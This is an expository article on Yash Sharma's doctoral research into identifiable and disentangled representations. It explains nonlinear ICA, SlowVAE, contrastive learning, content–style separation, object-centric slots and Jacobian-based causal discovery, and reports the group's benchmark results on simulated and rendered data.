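# Yash Sharma's research on identifiable and disentangled representations

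## The problem of recovering hidden factors, and Sharma's part in the work

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a shorter list of numbers that other programs can use. For example, rendering software might compute pictures of a teapot from ten numbers that set properties such as its position, rotation and hue. A neural network trained on the pictures receives only the pixels. Between 2020 and 2023, Yash Sharma, then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, studied when such a network can recover the ten numbers without any labels. He worked with Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge, Bernhard Schölkopf, Julius von Kügelgen and others.

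Each of those numbers is a factor of variation, a property of the scene that can change and that affects the data. The vector $z$ lists all the factors. The mixing function $g$ turns them into an observation, $x = g(z)$. It is the renderer for the teapot, and the physics of light, surfaces and camera for a photograph. The encoder $f$ is the trained network, and its output $f(x)$ is the representation. The composition $h = f \circ g$ maps the true factors directly to the representation. Nobody can compute $h$ for real photographs, because $g$ and $z$ are both unknown, but the theorems in this line of work concern its structure. The representation is disentangled if each component of $h(z)$ depends on only one factor, and entangled if a component mixes, for example, position with hue.

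Whether it matters that a representation loses information depends on its use. Sharma's doctoral thesis, *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* (2024), which joins three of the group's papers, gives driving as the example. A car's vision system has to locate an object as well as recognise it, so a representation that keeps the object's class but loses its position is a poor basis for decisions.

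### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Very different models can generate the same distribution of images. Assuming a few independent factors and training a flexible network to represent $g$ until the model matches the real distribution therefore doesn't determine which model is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable when this ambiguity cannot arise. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines this as the requirement that any two parameter settings that give the same distribution of observations must be the same setting. Its toy counterexample is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a deviation of 1 gives the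 same coin as a mean of 2 with a deviation of 2, and no number of tosses will tell them apart. Better training won't help either, because the ambiguity is in the model itself.

The same thing happens with images. Suppose that only two factors vary, horizontal position $z_1$ and hue $z_2$, and that they follow independent standard normal (Gaussian) distributions. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right),$$

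which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the new pair has exactly the same density as the old one, so it also consists of two independent standard normal factors. A second mixing function $g'$ can turn the axes back and then render, so that $g'(u) = g(z)$. It produces the same images as $g$, equally often. A model that has learned $g'$ fits the data perfectly and satisfies its own assumption of independent factors, but changing one of its factors both moves and recolours the teapot. Rotating by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees mixes the factors in this way, so there are infinitely many such models.

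Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. The standard example is a party where several microphones each record all the conversations, and the task is to separate the voices. When the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA recovers the sources up to their order and scale, because non-Gaussian sources lack the rotational symmetry that caused the problem above.

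When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is not enough to recover the factors, even if they are non-Gaussian. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions. The core of their argument comes from a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Given two observed quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first "factor" is $x_1$ itself. The second is the rank of $x_2$ among all observations that share the same $x_1$, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. That rank is spread evenly over the interval whatever the value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. The construction does not use the true factors and works equally well after any initial scrambling of the data, so independence is very easy to obtain. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent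 mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, explain why non-Gaussian factors no longer help, using a variant of the rotation that stretches each factor until it is Gaussian, rotates the factors, and then undoes the stretching. This mixes the factors but leaves their distribution unchanged.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) stated this result in terms of disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for two or more independent factors, whatever their density, infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve the joint distribution but make every new factor depend on every old one. A method that receives only $x$ cannot distinguish the old factors from the new ones, so whatever it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data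 sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify good models without labels.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, though, and the factors may be easier to recover from real data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this, and Sharma points out that there is no evidence that the counterexamples arise in practice. But a guarantee has to exclude every counterexample, which requires an assumption beyond independence, either about how the factors vary or about how they mix.

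Time is the oldest source of assumptions about the factors. If the data form a sequence, each factor must be independent of the others across all moments, not just at the same one, which gives many more constraints than unrelated snapshots do. A label or time stamp that shifts the distribution of the factors can serve a similar purpose. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from the 1999 result and describes such auxiliary variables as the remedy. The three papers in Sharma's thesis rely on pairs of related observations, such as neighbouring frames of a video or two altered copies of one photograph. Machine-learning researchers call these "positive pairs", and they call alterations such as cropping or changing colour "data augmentations".

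Restricting the mixing function is harder to get right. Too tight a restriction leaves only uninteresting functions. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of partial derivatives of $g$ is orthogonal everywhere, $g$ can only be a rotation or reflection plus a constant shift. Gresele and colleagues require only that the columns of that matrix be orthogonal to one another, which means roughly that each factor influences the image in its own direction. This excludes the well-known counterexamples, but according to Sharma there is still no full proof of identifiability. A 2023 paper by Jack Brady, Sharma and others also constrains the mixing, for scenes with several objects. Its representation consists of slots, each meant to describe one object.

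### How much a guarantee can promise

Even the best guarantee leaves something open. No data can settle whether position should be the first component or the second, or whether left or right counts as positive. The strongest result one can reasonably ask for is therefore recovery of each factor up to order, sign and scale:

$$h_i(z) = a_i \, z_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ is a reordering and each $a_i$ is a nonzero number. (Many theorems in nonlinear ICA settle for slightly less and let an invertible function bend each factor separately.) The identifiability literature calls recovery up to order and scale strong identifiability, and Sharma takes it as the criterion for disentanglement.

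Linear identifiability is weaker. It requires only that $h(z) = Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$. One linear map can then recover all the factors, but a single component may still mix position and hue. This is often good enough if the goal is only to train a simple classifier on the representation.

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) use a still weaker notion, block-identifiability, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. It means that a group of factors can be recovered with nothing else mixed in, but any invertible function, even a nonlinear one, may mix the factors within the group. In their setting, the group is the content, the factors that stay the same within every positive pair, while the factors that may change are the style. The ranking is a little rough, because a block result separates content from style, which a linear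 mixture does not.

### Two ways to train, and two scores

The group worked with two kinds of model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over possible factors, whose mean usually serves as the representation, and the decoder turns a sample from that distribution back into an image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

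The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, penalises encodings that differ from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution the modeller assumes for the factors. The prior is usually a set of independent standard normals, as in the rotation example, so it does not distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) broke this symmetry with SlowVAE, a model that adds a prior on how the factors change from one video frame to the next.

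Contrastive learning needs no decoder. It pulls the representations of a positive pair together and pushes unrelated observations apart. Its usual loss is InfoNCE, which Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x})/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x})/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

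Here $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the positive pair, $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ are $M$ other observations drawn at random (the negatives), and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The encoder typically scales its outputs to length 1, so $f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x})$ is the cosine of the angle between the two representations. One can read the fraction as the probability of picking the true partner of $x$ from $M+1$ candidates. If the encoder gave every image the same representation, this probability would be no better than chance, or one in ten with nine negatives. The loss is low only when positive pairs have similar representations and other pairs do not.

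The formula has no term for factors of variation, and it is not obvious that minimising it should recover any. To check whether it does, Zimmermann and colleagues used two scores. R² is the share of variation explained by a linear regression between the recovered and the true factors, so it tests recovery up to a linear map. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests recovery factor by factor. To compute it, they matched each true factor with one component of the representation and averaged the absolute correlations. In the example of the teapot with rotated axes, a linear regression undoes the rotation exactly, so R² is 1, but each component correlates with its matched factor at only $1/\sqrt{2}$, so MCC is about 0.71. A high R² alone is therefore no evidence of disentanglement. Both scores require the true factors, which nobody has for ordinary photographs, which is why so much of the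 testing used synthetic and rendered images.

### Three questions and their authors

Sharma defended the thesis in September 2024. It sets out three questions and answers each with one paper.

- What do representations represent? Von Kügelgen and colleagues answer that networks trained on augmented copies of images keep the content and tend to discard the style.
- When do representations disentangle? According to Zimmermann and colleagues, contrastive learning can do it if every factor is able to change within a positive pair and the changes follow a suitable distribution.
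- Is disentanglement possible in practice? Klindt and colleagues measured the position and size of objects in natural video and found mostly small changes with occasional large jumps, a pattern that a proof can exploit.

The papers form an argument that standard augmentations lose information, that pairs in which everything can change would preserve it, and that video may supply such pairs. The group wrote them in the reverse order, starting with the work on video in 2020.

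Sharma shared first authorship on all three, and the thesis states who did what. For the video paper, Bethge had repeatedly proposed the underlying idea to the lab, and David Klindt conceived the model. Ivan Ustyuzhaninov, Klindt and Brendel proved the theorem. Sharma ran the main experiments with Klindt and Lukas Schott. He also designed Natural Sprites, one of the paper's two new data sets, and Schott designed the other, KITTI Masks. For the contrastive paper, Brendel started the project and derived the theory with Roland Zimmermann and Steffen Schneider, while Zimmermann and Sharma implemented and ran the experiments. Zimmermann also created the paper's data set of rendered teapots, 3DIdent.

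Sharma contributed most to the paper on content and style, leading all the experiments and designing the Causal3DIdent data set with von Kügelgen's help. Von Kügelgen worked on the theory, and Luigi Gresele suggested the link to research on multiple views of the same data. Sharma's one contribution to the theory was to suggest the prior work used to prove the theorem about encoders that need not be invertible, the case closest to contrastive learning in practice. The statement covers only these three papers. For the 2023 paper on scenes with several objects, the thesis lists the authors but not what each contributed.

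## What the theorems prove and what they assume

The group's proofs all start from an assumption about the factors or the mixing function, suppose that a trained model fits the data perfectly under that assumption, and work out which maps $h = f \circ g$ are still possible. Infinitely many entangled maps remain if the factors are only assumed to be independent, but enough extra structure rules these out and leaves only simple maps. A perfect fit means unlimited data and training that reaches the global optimum, so the theorems describe an ideal case rather than any particular training run.

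### When every factor can change

Klindt and colleagues assume pairs of neighbouring video frames. The factors of the first frame are independent standard normals. Each factor then changes independently of the others, so that

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i |z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|^\alpha\Big).$$

This is a generalized Laplace distribution. The rate $\lambda$ controls the typical size of a change, and the exponent $\alpha$ controls the shape. The distribution is Gaussian when $\alpha = 2$ and an ordinary Laplace when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is below 2, very small changes and rare large jumps are both more common than under a Gaussian, which is what "sparse" means here. The theorem requires $\alpha < 2$, a mixing function that never maps two different sets of factors to the same image, and a model with the true values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Under these conditions,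 $h$ can only reorder the factors and flip their signs.

The teapot with rotated axes shows why. Suppose that between two frames the teapot moves by 1 and its hue stays the same, so the change is $(1, 0)$. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same change is $(0.71, 0.71)$. Its L1 length, the sum of the absolute values, rises from 1 to 1.41. With $\alpha = 1$ and a rate of 6, the value that Klindt and colleagues used, the density is multiplied by $e^{-6 \times 0.41}$, or about a twelfth. A Gaussian density would stay the same, because it depends on the sum of squares, which is 1 on both sets of axes. The rotated model gives a higher density to changes in which position and hue shift by equal amounts, but these are rare in the data. The rotated model therefore cannot match the distribution of frame pairs, even though it matches the distribution of single frames perfectly.

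The proof extends this to every possible $h$, including nonlinear ones. Because the mixing function is one-to-one, a model that reproduces the distribution of image pairs also reproduces the distribution of factor pairs, so applying $h$ to both members of a pair must leave their joint density unchanged. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda\Big(\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_\alpha^\alpha - \|h(z_t) - h(z_{t-1})\|_\alpha^\alpha\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|z_t\|_2^2 - \|h(z_t)\|_2^2\Big),$$

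where $\|v\|_\alpha^\alpha$ is the sum of the $|v_i|^\alpha$. If the two frames are identical, the left side is zero, so $h$ keeps every point at its original distance from the origin. The right side is then zero for every pair, so $h$ also preserves the $\alpha$-distance between any two points. By the Mazur–Ulam theorem, a map that preserves distances in this way is linear apart from a possible shift, and here the fixed origin rules out the shift. (The classical theorem is about norms, which means $\alpha \geq 1$. Smaller exponents need an extension of it.)

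Each column of the remaining matrix is the image of a unit step along one axis, so it has $\alpha$-length 1. The matrix also preserves volume, so by Hadamard's inequality the product of its columns' Euclidean lengths is at least 1. For $\alpha < 2$, a vector's Euclidean length is at most its $\alpha$-length, and the two are equal only if the vector lies along an axis. Every column must therefore have a single nonzero entry, either 1 or −1. At $\alpha = 2$ the two lengths are the same, so the argument no longer forces the columns to lie along the axes, and rotations are possible again.

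SlowVAE, the model built on this theorem, uses $\alpha = 1$. It adds a penalty to the usual VAE objective when the encoding of the second frame is improbable given the first. Klindt and colleagues multiply this penalty by about 10, but they note that the objective is a true lower bound on the likelihood only for multipliers up to 1. So SlowVAE doesn't quite maximise the fit that the theorem is about. They also note other gaps between the theorem and practice. An object hidden behind another may leave no trace in the image, in which case the mixing function is not one-to-one, and real factors may depend on one another.

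Contrastive learning has no decoder and no explicit prior, so Zimmermann and colleagues first had to show that InfoNCE fits a distribution at all. They place the factors on a sphere, to match encoders that scale their outputs to length 1. They assume that all points on the sphere are equally likely and that the partner of $z$ in a positive pair follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution,

$$p(\tilde{z} \mid z) = C_p^{-1} e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde{z}}.$$

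This distribution is the spherical counterpart of an isotropic Gaussian. Its density is highest at $z$ and falls off equally in all directions, and the partner tends to be closer to $z$ when $\kappa$ is larger. The density is positive everywhere, so every factor can change within a pair.

As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the InfoNCE loss, apart from constants, approaches the average cross-entropy between this distribution and one that the encoder defines:

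$$\mathcal{L} - \log M + \log|\mathcal{Z}| \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid z),\, q_h(\cdot \mid z)\big)\big], \qquad q_h(\tilde{z} \mid z) = C_h(z)^{-1} e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde{z})/\tau}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the surface area of the sphere, and the cross-entropy $H$ is lowest when $q_h$ equals $p$. The numerator of InfoNCE gives the exponential in $q_h$. The negatives are random observations, and an average over many of them approximates the integral over the sphere that defines the normalising constant $C_h(z)$. This approximation holds only if the random observations cover the sphere evenly, which is why the proof needs the uniform assumption.

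At the optimum, then, $q_h = p$. Comparing the two densities at $\tilde{z} = z$ shows that their normalising constants agree, provided the encoder can scale its outputs to a suitable radius. The exponents must therefore agree as well, which gives

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde{z}) = \tau\kappa\, z^\top \tilde{z} \quad \text{for all } z, \tilde{z}.$$

A map that preserves all dot products up to a constant preserves all angles, so it can only rotate or reflect the sphere. $h$ is therefore an orthogonal linear map, which gives linear identifiability but not disentanglement. No proof could rule out this rotation under the same assumptions, because rotating the sphere leaves the assumed distributions unchanged.

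To remove it, Zimmermann and colleagues change the assumption. They replace the sphere with a convex region, such as a box in which each factor has its own range, and the dot product in the loss with a negative distance $-\delta$. They assume that the partner's density falls off as $e^{-\delta(z, \tilde{z})}$. The steps are the same as before. The loss tends to a cross-entropy, its minimizers preserve $\delta$, and a theorem of Mankiewicz from 1972 makes $h$ linear apart from a shift. Now let $\delta$ be an Lp distance,

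$$\delta(z, \tilde{z}) = \Big(\sum_i |z_i - \tilde{z}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \geq 1,\; p \neq 2.$$

In two dimensions, the points at distance 1 from a centre form a circle if $p = 2$, a diamond if $p = 1$ and a rounded square if $p = 3$. Turning a circle by any angle leaves it unchanged, but the other two shapes are unchanged only by quarter turns. So if $p$ is 1 or 3, $h$ can only reorder, flip and rescale the factors.

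Exponents above 2 work here as well as those below it, so sparse changes are not the only way to identify the true axes. The guarantee requires the loss to use the same distance as the process that generated the pairs, so choosing the loss requires knowing something about how the factors change.

### When some factors never change

The usual way of making positive pairs breaks these assumptions. Practitioners choose crops and colour changes that preserve the object's class, so at least one factor never changes within a pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues analyse this case in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. Within each pair, the content $c$ stays the same and a random subset of the style factors $s$ changes. Every style factor must have a positive probability of changing, and when it changes, it must be able to take any value close to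 the old one. The factors need not be independent. Content factors may depend on one another, and style may depend on content.

Their reading of augmentation is causal. In a structural causal model, a function computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term:

$$c := \phi_c(u_c), \qquad s := \phi_s(c, u_s).$$

Content may influence style, but not the reverse. For example, an animal's species affects its colour, since hares are more often brown than blue, but painting a hare blue does not change its species. To find what a photograph would have looked like if its style had been different and everything else the same, one keeps the noise terms that produced it, replaces $\phi_s$ with a new function $\tilde{\phi}_s(c, u_s, u_A)$, where $u_A$ is the randomness of the augmentation, and renders the result. Causal theorists call the result a counterfactual, and they call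 the replacement a soft intervention because it changes how style is generated without setting it to a chosen value. On this reading, a recoloured photograph of a brown hare shows how the same hare would have looked if its colour had been different.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove three versions of their result. In the first, a generative model fits the image pairs. In the second, an invertible encoder only has to give both images of a pair the same values in as many outputs as there are content factors. Practical encoders are not invertible, however, and one that is rewarded only for agreement can give every image the same output. The third version prevents this by also rewarding entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The encoder has one output between 0 and 1 for each of the $n_c$ content factors, and it minimises

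$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|^2\big] - H(f(x)).$$

With many negatives, InfoNCE approximates this loss, because pulling positive pairs together rewards agreement and pushing other pairs apart rewards spread.

The first step of the proof is to find the lowest possible value of the loss by applying Darmois's construction, which produced the counterexamples to nonlinear ICA, to the content alone. The resulting outputs are spread evenly over the unit cube, which maximizes entropy, and are identical within every pair. Any other minimizer must therefore also reach maximum entropy and perfect agreement within pairs. If it depended on a style factor anywhere, some pairs would have different outputs, because that factor changes with positive probability. This would contradict perfect agreement, so the outputs are a function of content only. The last step uses a result from Zimmermann and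 colleagues to show that this function is invertible, since it turns the content distribution into a uniform one.

The encoder block-identifies the content, but this result depends on choosing the right number of outputs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also warn that pixel operations tend to change several factors in a correlated way, which may violate the condition that style can take any nearby value.

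Much the same loss thus keeps every factor in one theorem and discards some in the other, because the theorems make different assumptions about the pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that every factor can change within a pair. No informative output can then be identical within all pairs, and the encoder does best by representing how close the two observations are in every factor. The other theorem assumes that some factors never change. An encoder can then reach perfect agreement by using only those factors, and encoding any of the style factors, which do change, makes the agreement worse. A network trained on recoloured photographs will therefore tend to lose hue, even if a later task needs it.

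### Assumptions about the mixing alone

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) deals with scenes containing several objects. Unlike the results above, it puts all its structural assumptions on the mixing function and assumes almost nothing about how the factors vary. Every combination of factors must be possible, but the objects may depend on one another in any way, and single images are enough.

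They divide the factors into slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of equal size, one for each object. Let $I_k(z)$ be the set of pixels that respond to slot $k$, meaning the pixels $n$ for which the derivative $\partial g_n / \partial z_k$ is not zero at $z$. The mixing function is compositional if, for every scene $z$ and any two different slots $k$ and $j$,

$$I_k(z) \cap I_j(z) = \emptyset.$$

Each pixel then depends on at most one slot, though the pixels that belong to each slot may differ from scene to scene. A shadow that one object casts on another breaks the condition, because the shaded pixels depend on both objects.

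Compositionality does not stop a single slot from describing two objects, which is why there is a second condition. Let $J_S(z)$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of the pixels in a set $S$. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes of the factors can alter those pixels. The mixing function is irreducible if, for every scene, every slot $k$ and every division of $I_k(z)$ into two parts $S_1$ and $S_2$,

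$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1 \cup S_2}(z) < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1}(z) + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}(z).$$

Suppose a slot held the horizontal and vertical positions of two separate balls. The pixels of each ball have rank 2 and all of them together have rank 4, which equals the sum of the two ranks, so the slot is reducible. If a slot instead holds the position of one rigid teapot, the spout and the body each have rank 2, but the whole teapot also has rank 2 because the spout and the body share their information.

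The theorem covers any smooth, invertible encoder whose inverse, the decoder, is also compositional. Each slot that such an encoder produces is an invertible function of exactly one true slot. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an inferred slot held information about pixels from two objects. Parts of an object share information with each other but not with parts of other objects, so storing everything needed for those pixels in one slot would use up too many of its dimensions. The representation could then no longer hold the entire scene, and the encoder would not be invertible. Spreading the information for some pixel over several slots instead would make the decoder non-compositional.

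The theorem does not determine the order of the slots or how information is arranged within each one, so an object's position and hue may still be mixed. It also requires the representation to have exactly as many dimensions as there are true factors. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the most successful object-centric models often have more, and the theorem does not currently cover those models.

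### Factors and causes

None of these results recovers a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Klindt and colleagues assume independent factors, so there are no arrows between factors to find. The work on content and style uses a causal model, but it assumes the arrow from content to style, and the trained encoder provides no evidence for it. Brady and colleagues allow objects to affect one another but don't determine which affects which.

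*Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA* (Reizinger, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does recover a graph, but in a different setting. Its causal variables are measured quantities, such as altitude and temperature, rather than hidden properties of an image. Each variable $X_i$ depends on its direct causes and a hidden noise term $N_i$. The mixing function turns the noise terms into the variables, and ICA learns to reverse it.

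Their model is LiNGAM, a method that Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006 for linear relations with non-Gaussian noise. Take a chain in which $X_1 = N_1$, $X_2 = aX_1 + N_2$ and $X_3 = bX_2 + N_3$. The matrix that turns noise into variables, and its inverse, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ a & 1 & 0 \\ ab & b & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -a & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -b & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

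The first matrix has an entry $ab$ because $N_1$ affects $X_3$ through $X_2$. The second matrix, its inverse, has a zero in the same position because the graph has no arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$. Below the diagonal, the nonzero entries of the inverse correspond exactly to the arrows of the graph.

If the relations are nonlinear, the Jacobian of the unmixing function (its matrix of partial derivatives) plays the same role. Computing $N_i$ requires only $X_i$ and its direct causes, so the derivative of $N_i$ with respect to any other variable is zero. The converse, that every arrow produces a nonzero entry, requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not happen to cancel. The proof also assumes independent noise terms, a graph without cycles, no unmeasured common causes, and relations that determine each noise term uniquely.

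ICA recovers the noise terms only up to order, sign and scale. Changing their signs or scales does not create or remove zeros. A wrong order would shuffle the rows, but in a graph without cycles, causes can always be listed before effects, which puts all the nonzero entries on or below the diagonal. Reizinger and colleagues prove that this requirement resolves the order as far as is necessary to recover the graph. Linear identifiability would not be enough, because a leftover rotation could fill in the zeros. Their result therefore depends on another theorem guaranteeing that each noise term is recovered separately, and they obtain that recovery from contrastive learning on data that are not independent draws from one fixed distribution.

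Finding the causal graph may require less than full ICA. Building on Reizinger's result, Montagna (2025) proves in *On the identifiability of causal graphs with multiple environments* that, for Gaussian noise and arbitrary invertible nonlinear relations, two additional data sets with sufficiently different noise variances determine the whole graph. Two are enough for any number of variables because the graph depends only on which entries of the unmixing function's Jacobian are zero at a single point, whereas ICA has to recover the function everywhere.

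*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021), which Sharma co-authored, recovers hidden factors and a causal graph together. It proves that if each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or observed actions, the sparsest graph that fits the data gives the true graph and separates the factors, provided that these dependencies vary enough and that the pattern of arrows singles out each factor. In this framework, SlowVAE assumes the simplest such graph, in which each factor depends only on its own past.

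The table compares the five main results.

| Result | Main assumptions | What a perfect fit leaves open | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Independent factors whose changes follow a generalized Laplace law with $\alpha < 2$ | Order and signs of the factors | No |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Uniform factors on a sphere, von Mises-Fisher pairs; or a convex region with a known Lp distance, $p \neq 2$ | A rotation or reflection; with the Lp distance, only order, signs and scale | No |
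| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Content identical within pairs, every style factor sometimes changes; dependence allowed | Any invertible function of the content; style is lost | Assumed |
| Brady and colleagues | Compositional and irreducible mixing; dependence allowed | Order of the slots and any invertible function within each | No |
| Reizinger and colleagues | Measured variables, no cycles or hidden common causes, separately recovered noise terms | Signs and scales of the noise terms | Yes |

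## Tests on synthetic and rendered data

Computing MCC and R² requires the true factors, so the group mostly used factors it generated itself, and in one case factors measured from the outlines of pedestrians. Generated factors also make failures easier to interpret. If a network trained on photographs gives an entangled representation, the cause may be poor training, a weak encoder or data that break an assumption of the theorem. With generated factors, an experimenter can satisfy every assumption, check that recovery works, and then break the assumptions one at a time. The scores below come from papers published between 2021 and 2023, which used networks that are small by today's standards.

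### Simulated factors

Zimmermann and colleagues drew ten factors at random and passed them through a mixing function, a network with three hidden layers and random weights. They controlled the weights to keep the mixing invertible, and trained a second network on its outputs with a contrastive loss. For comparison, they scored the raw observations without an encoder, which gave an R² of about 67% and an MCC of about 47%. A network trained with the true factors as labels scored above 99% on both.

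When the data met the assumptions, contrastive learning performed nearly as well as the network trained with labels. R² was 99.4% when the factors were spread evenly over a sphere and the pairs followed a von Mises-Fisher distribution. MCC was 98.6% when the factors lay in a box and the pairs followed a Laplace distribution.

R² hardly changed when Sharma and his co-authors broke the assumptions by changing the distribution of the pairs, spreading the factors unevenly and removing the bounds on the space. The lowest score was 98.1%. MCC was much more sensitive to broken assumptions, as these results for evenly spread factors show.

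| Distribution of pairs | Distribution assumed by the loss | Space of the representation | MCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | Box | 98.6 |
| Exponent 3 | Laplace | Box | 98.8 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Box | 99.8 |
| Laplace | Laplace | Unbounded | 98.6 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | Unbounded | 59.7 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Unbounded | 58.3 |
| Gaussian | Exponent 3 | Unbounded | 43.8 |

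MCC falls sharply only when the representation is unbounded and either the pairs or the loss is Gaussian. The factors are then free to rotate, as the theory predicts. With Gaussian pairs, a Gaussian loss and no bounds, R² is 99.6% while MCC is only 58.3%, so the network has found all the factors but mixed them together. The 43.8% in the last row is no better than the score of the raw observations.

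The theorem does not cover factors that lie in a box and have Gaussian changes, yet MCC in this case is 99.8%. Zimmermann and colleagues think the box is the likely reason, because its sides line up with the true axes and a rotated box no longer fits into the original one. Known limits on the factors can thus rule out rotations, as a suitable distribution of changes does.

Even linear recovery failed under one violation, in which Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the factors more and more tightly around one point while leaving the distribution within pairs unchanged. R² stayed high at first, but dropped sharply once the factors as a whole were more concentrated than the partners within a pair. Two unrelated observations are then typically as similar as a positive pair, so the contrastive loss can no longer distinguish the two cases.

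Klindt and colleagues ran a similar simulation with twenty factors that changed over time in Laplace-distributed steps. They replaced SlowVAE with SlowFlow, an invertible network that computes the likelihood exactly and is therefore closer to the setting of their theorem. After five layers of mixing, SlowFlow reached an MCC of 0.975, compared with 0.902 for permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), a nonlinear ICA method that Hyvärinen and Morioka developed in 2017.

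### Sprites and pedestrians

Klindt and colleagues tested SlowVAE itself on images, starting with dSprites, a set of pictures of a white square, ellipse or heart that varies in size, orientation and position. They formed pairs by changing each factor according to a Laplace distribution. SlowVAE reached an MCC of 69.8, compared with 67.9 for PCL and 56.9 for Ada-GVAE, a VAE designed for pairs in which only some factors differ. With a Gaussian prior in place of the Laplace one, SlowVAE scored 52.0 at best, as one would expect from the theorem.

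On MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects moved by a robot arm, SlowVAE scored below Ada-GVAE on five of six disentanglement measures. The comparison is loose because the Ada-GVAE scores came from an earlier paper that formed pairs slightly differently and selected a model for each random seed. Klindt and colleagues instead used the same settings, chosen without labels, for all their data sets.

They also built two benchmarks from real motion. For Natural Sprites, they measured how objects move and change size in YouTube videos and rendered simple shapes that follow these changes. KITTI Masks contains 2,120 sequences of pedestrian silhouettes, 84,626 frames in all, from street videos, many filmed from a car. Its "true" factors are measured from the silhouettes, since no renderer set them: the horizontal and vertical centre and the number of pixels covered. The pairs are either adjacent frames,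 0.05 seconds apart on average, or frames up to five steps apart, 0.15 seconds apart on average.

Zimmermann and colleagues later also ran their contrastive method on KITTI Masks. The table gives mean MCC over ten random seeds, and the two contrastive rows are for an unbounded representation.

| Method | Natural Sprites (continuous) | KITTI Masks, 0.05 s | KITTI Masks, 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | 51.7 | 52.6 | 58.5 |
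| Ada-GVAE | 48.4 | 62.6 | 67.6 |
| SlowVAE | 49.1 | 66.1 | 79.6 |
| Contrastive, Laplace loss | not tested | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Contrastive, Gaussian loss | not tested | 58.3 | 60.2 |

SlowVAE clearly outscores PCL and Ada-GVAE on KITTI Masks at the longer gap, but it is less clear that the sparse prior is the reason. With a Gaussian prior, SlowVAE's score at 0.15 seconds depended strongly on the prior's weight, but the best of the six weights Klindt and colleagues tried gave 78.2, almost the same as the 79.6 with the sparse prior. The contrastive results are better evidence for sparsity, because the two versions of the contrastive method differ only in the distribution that the loss assumes, and the Laplace version scores 19 points higher at both gaps. The contrastive method also does much better than SlowVAE on adjacent frames. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that SlowVAE's decoder is not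 expressive enough when the two frames are nearly identical.

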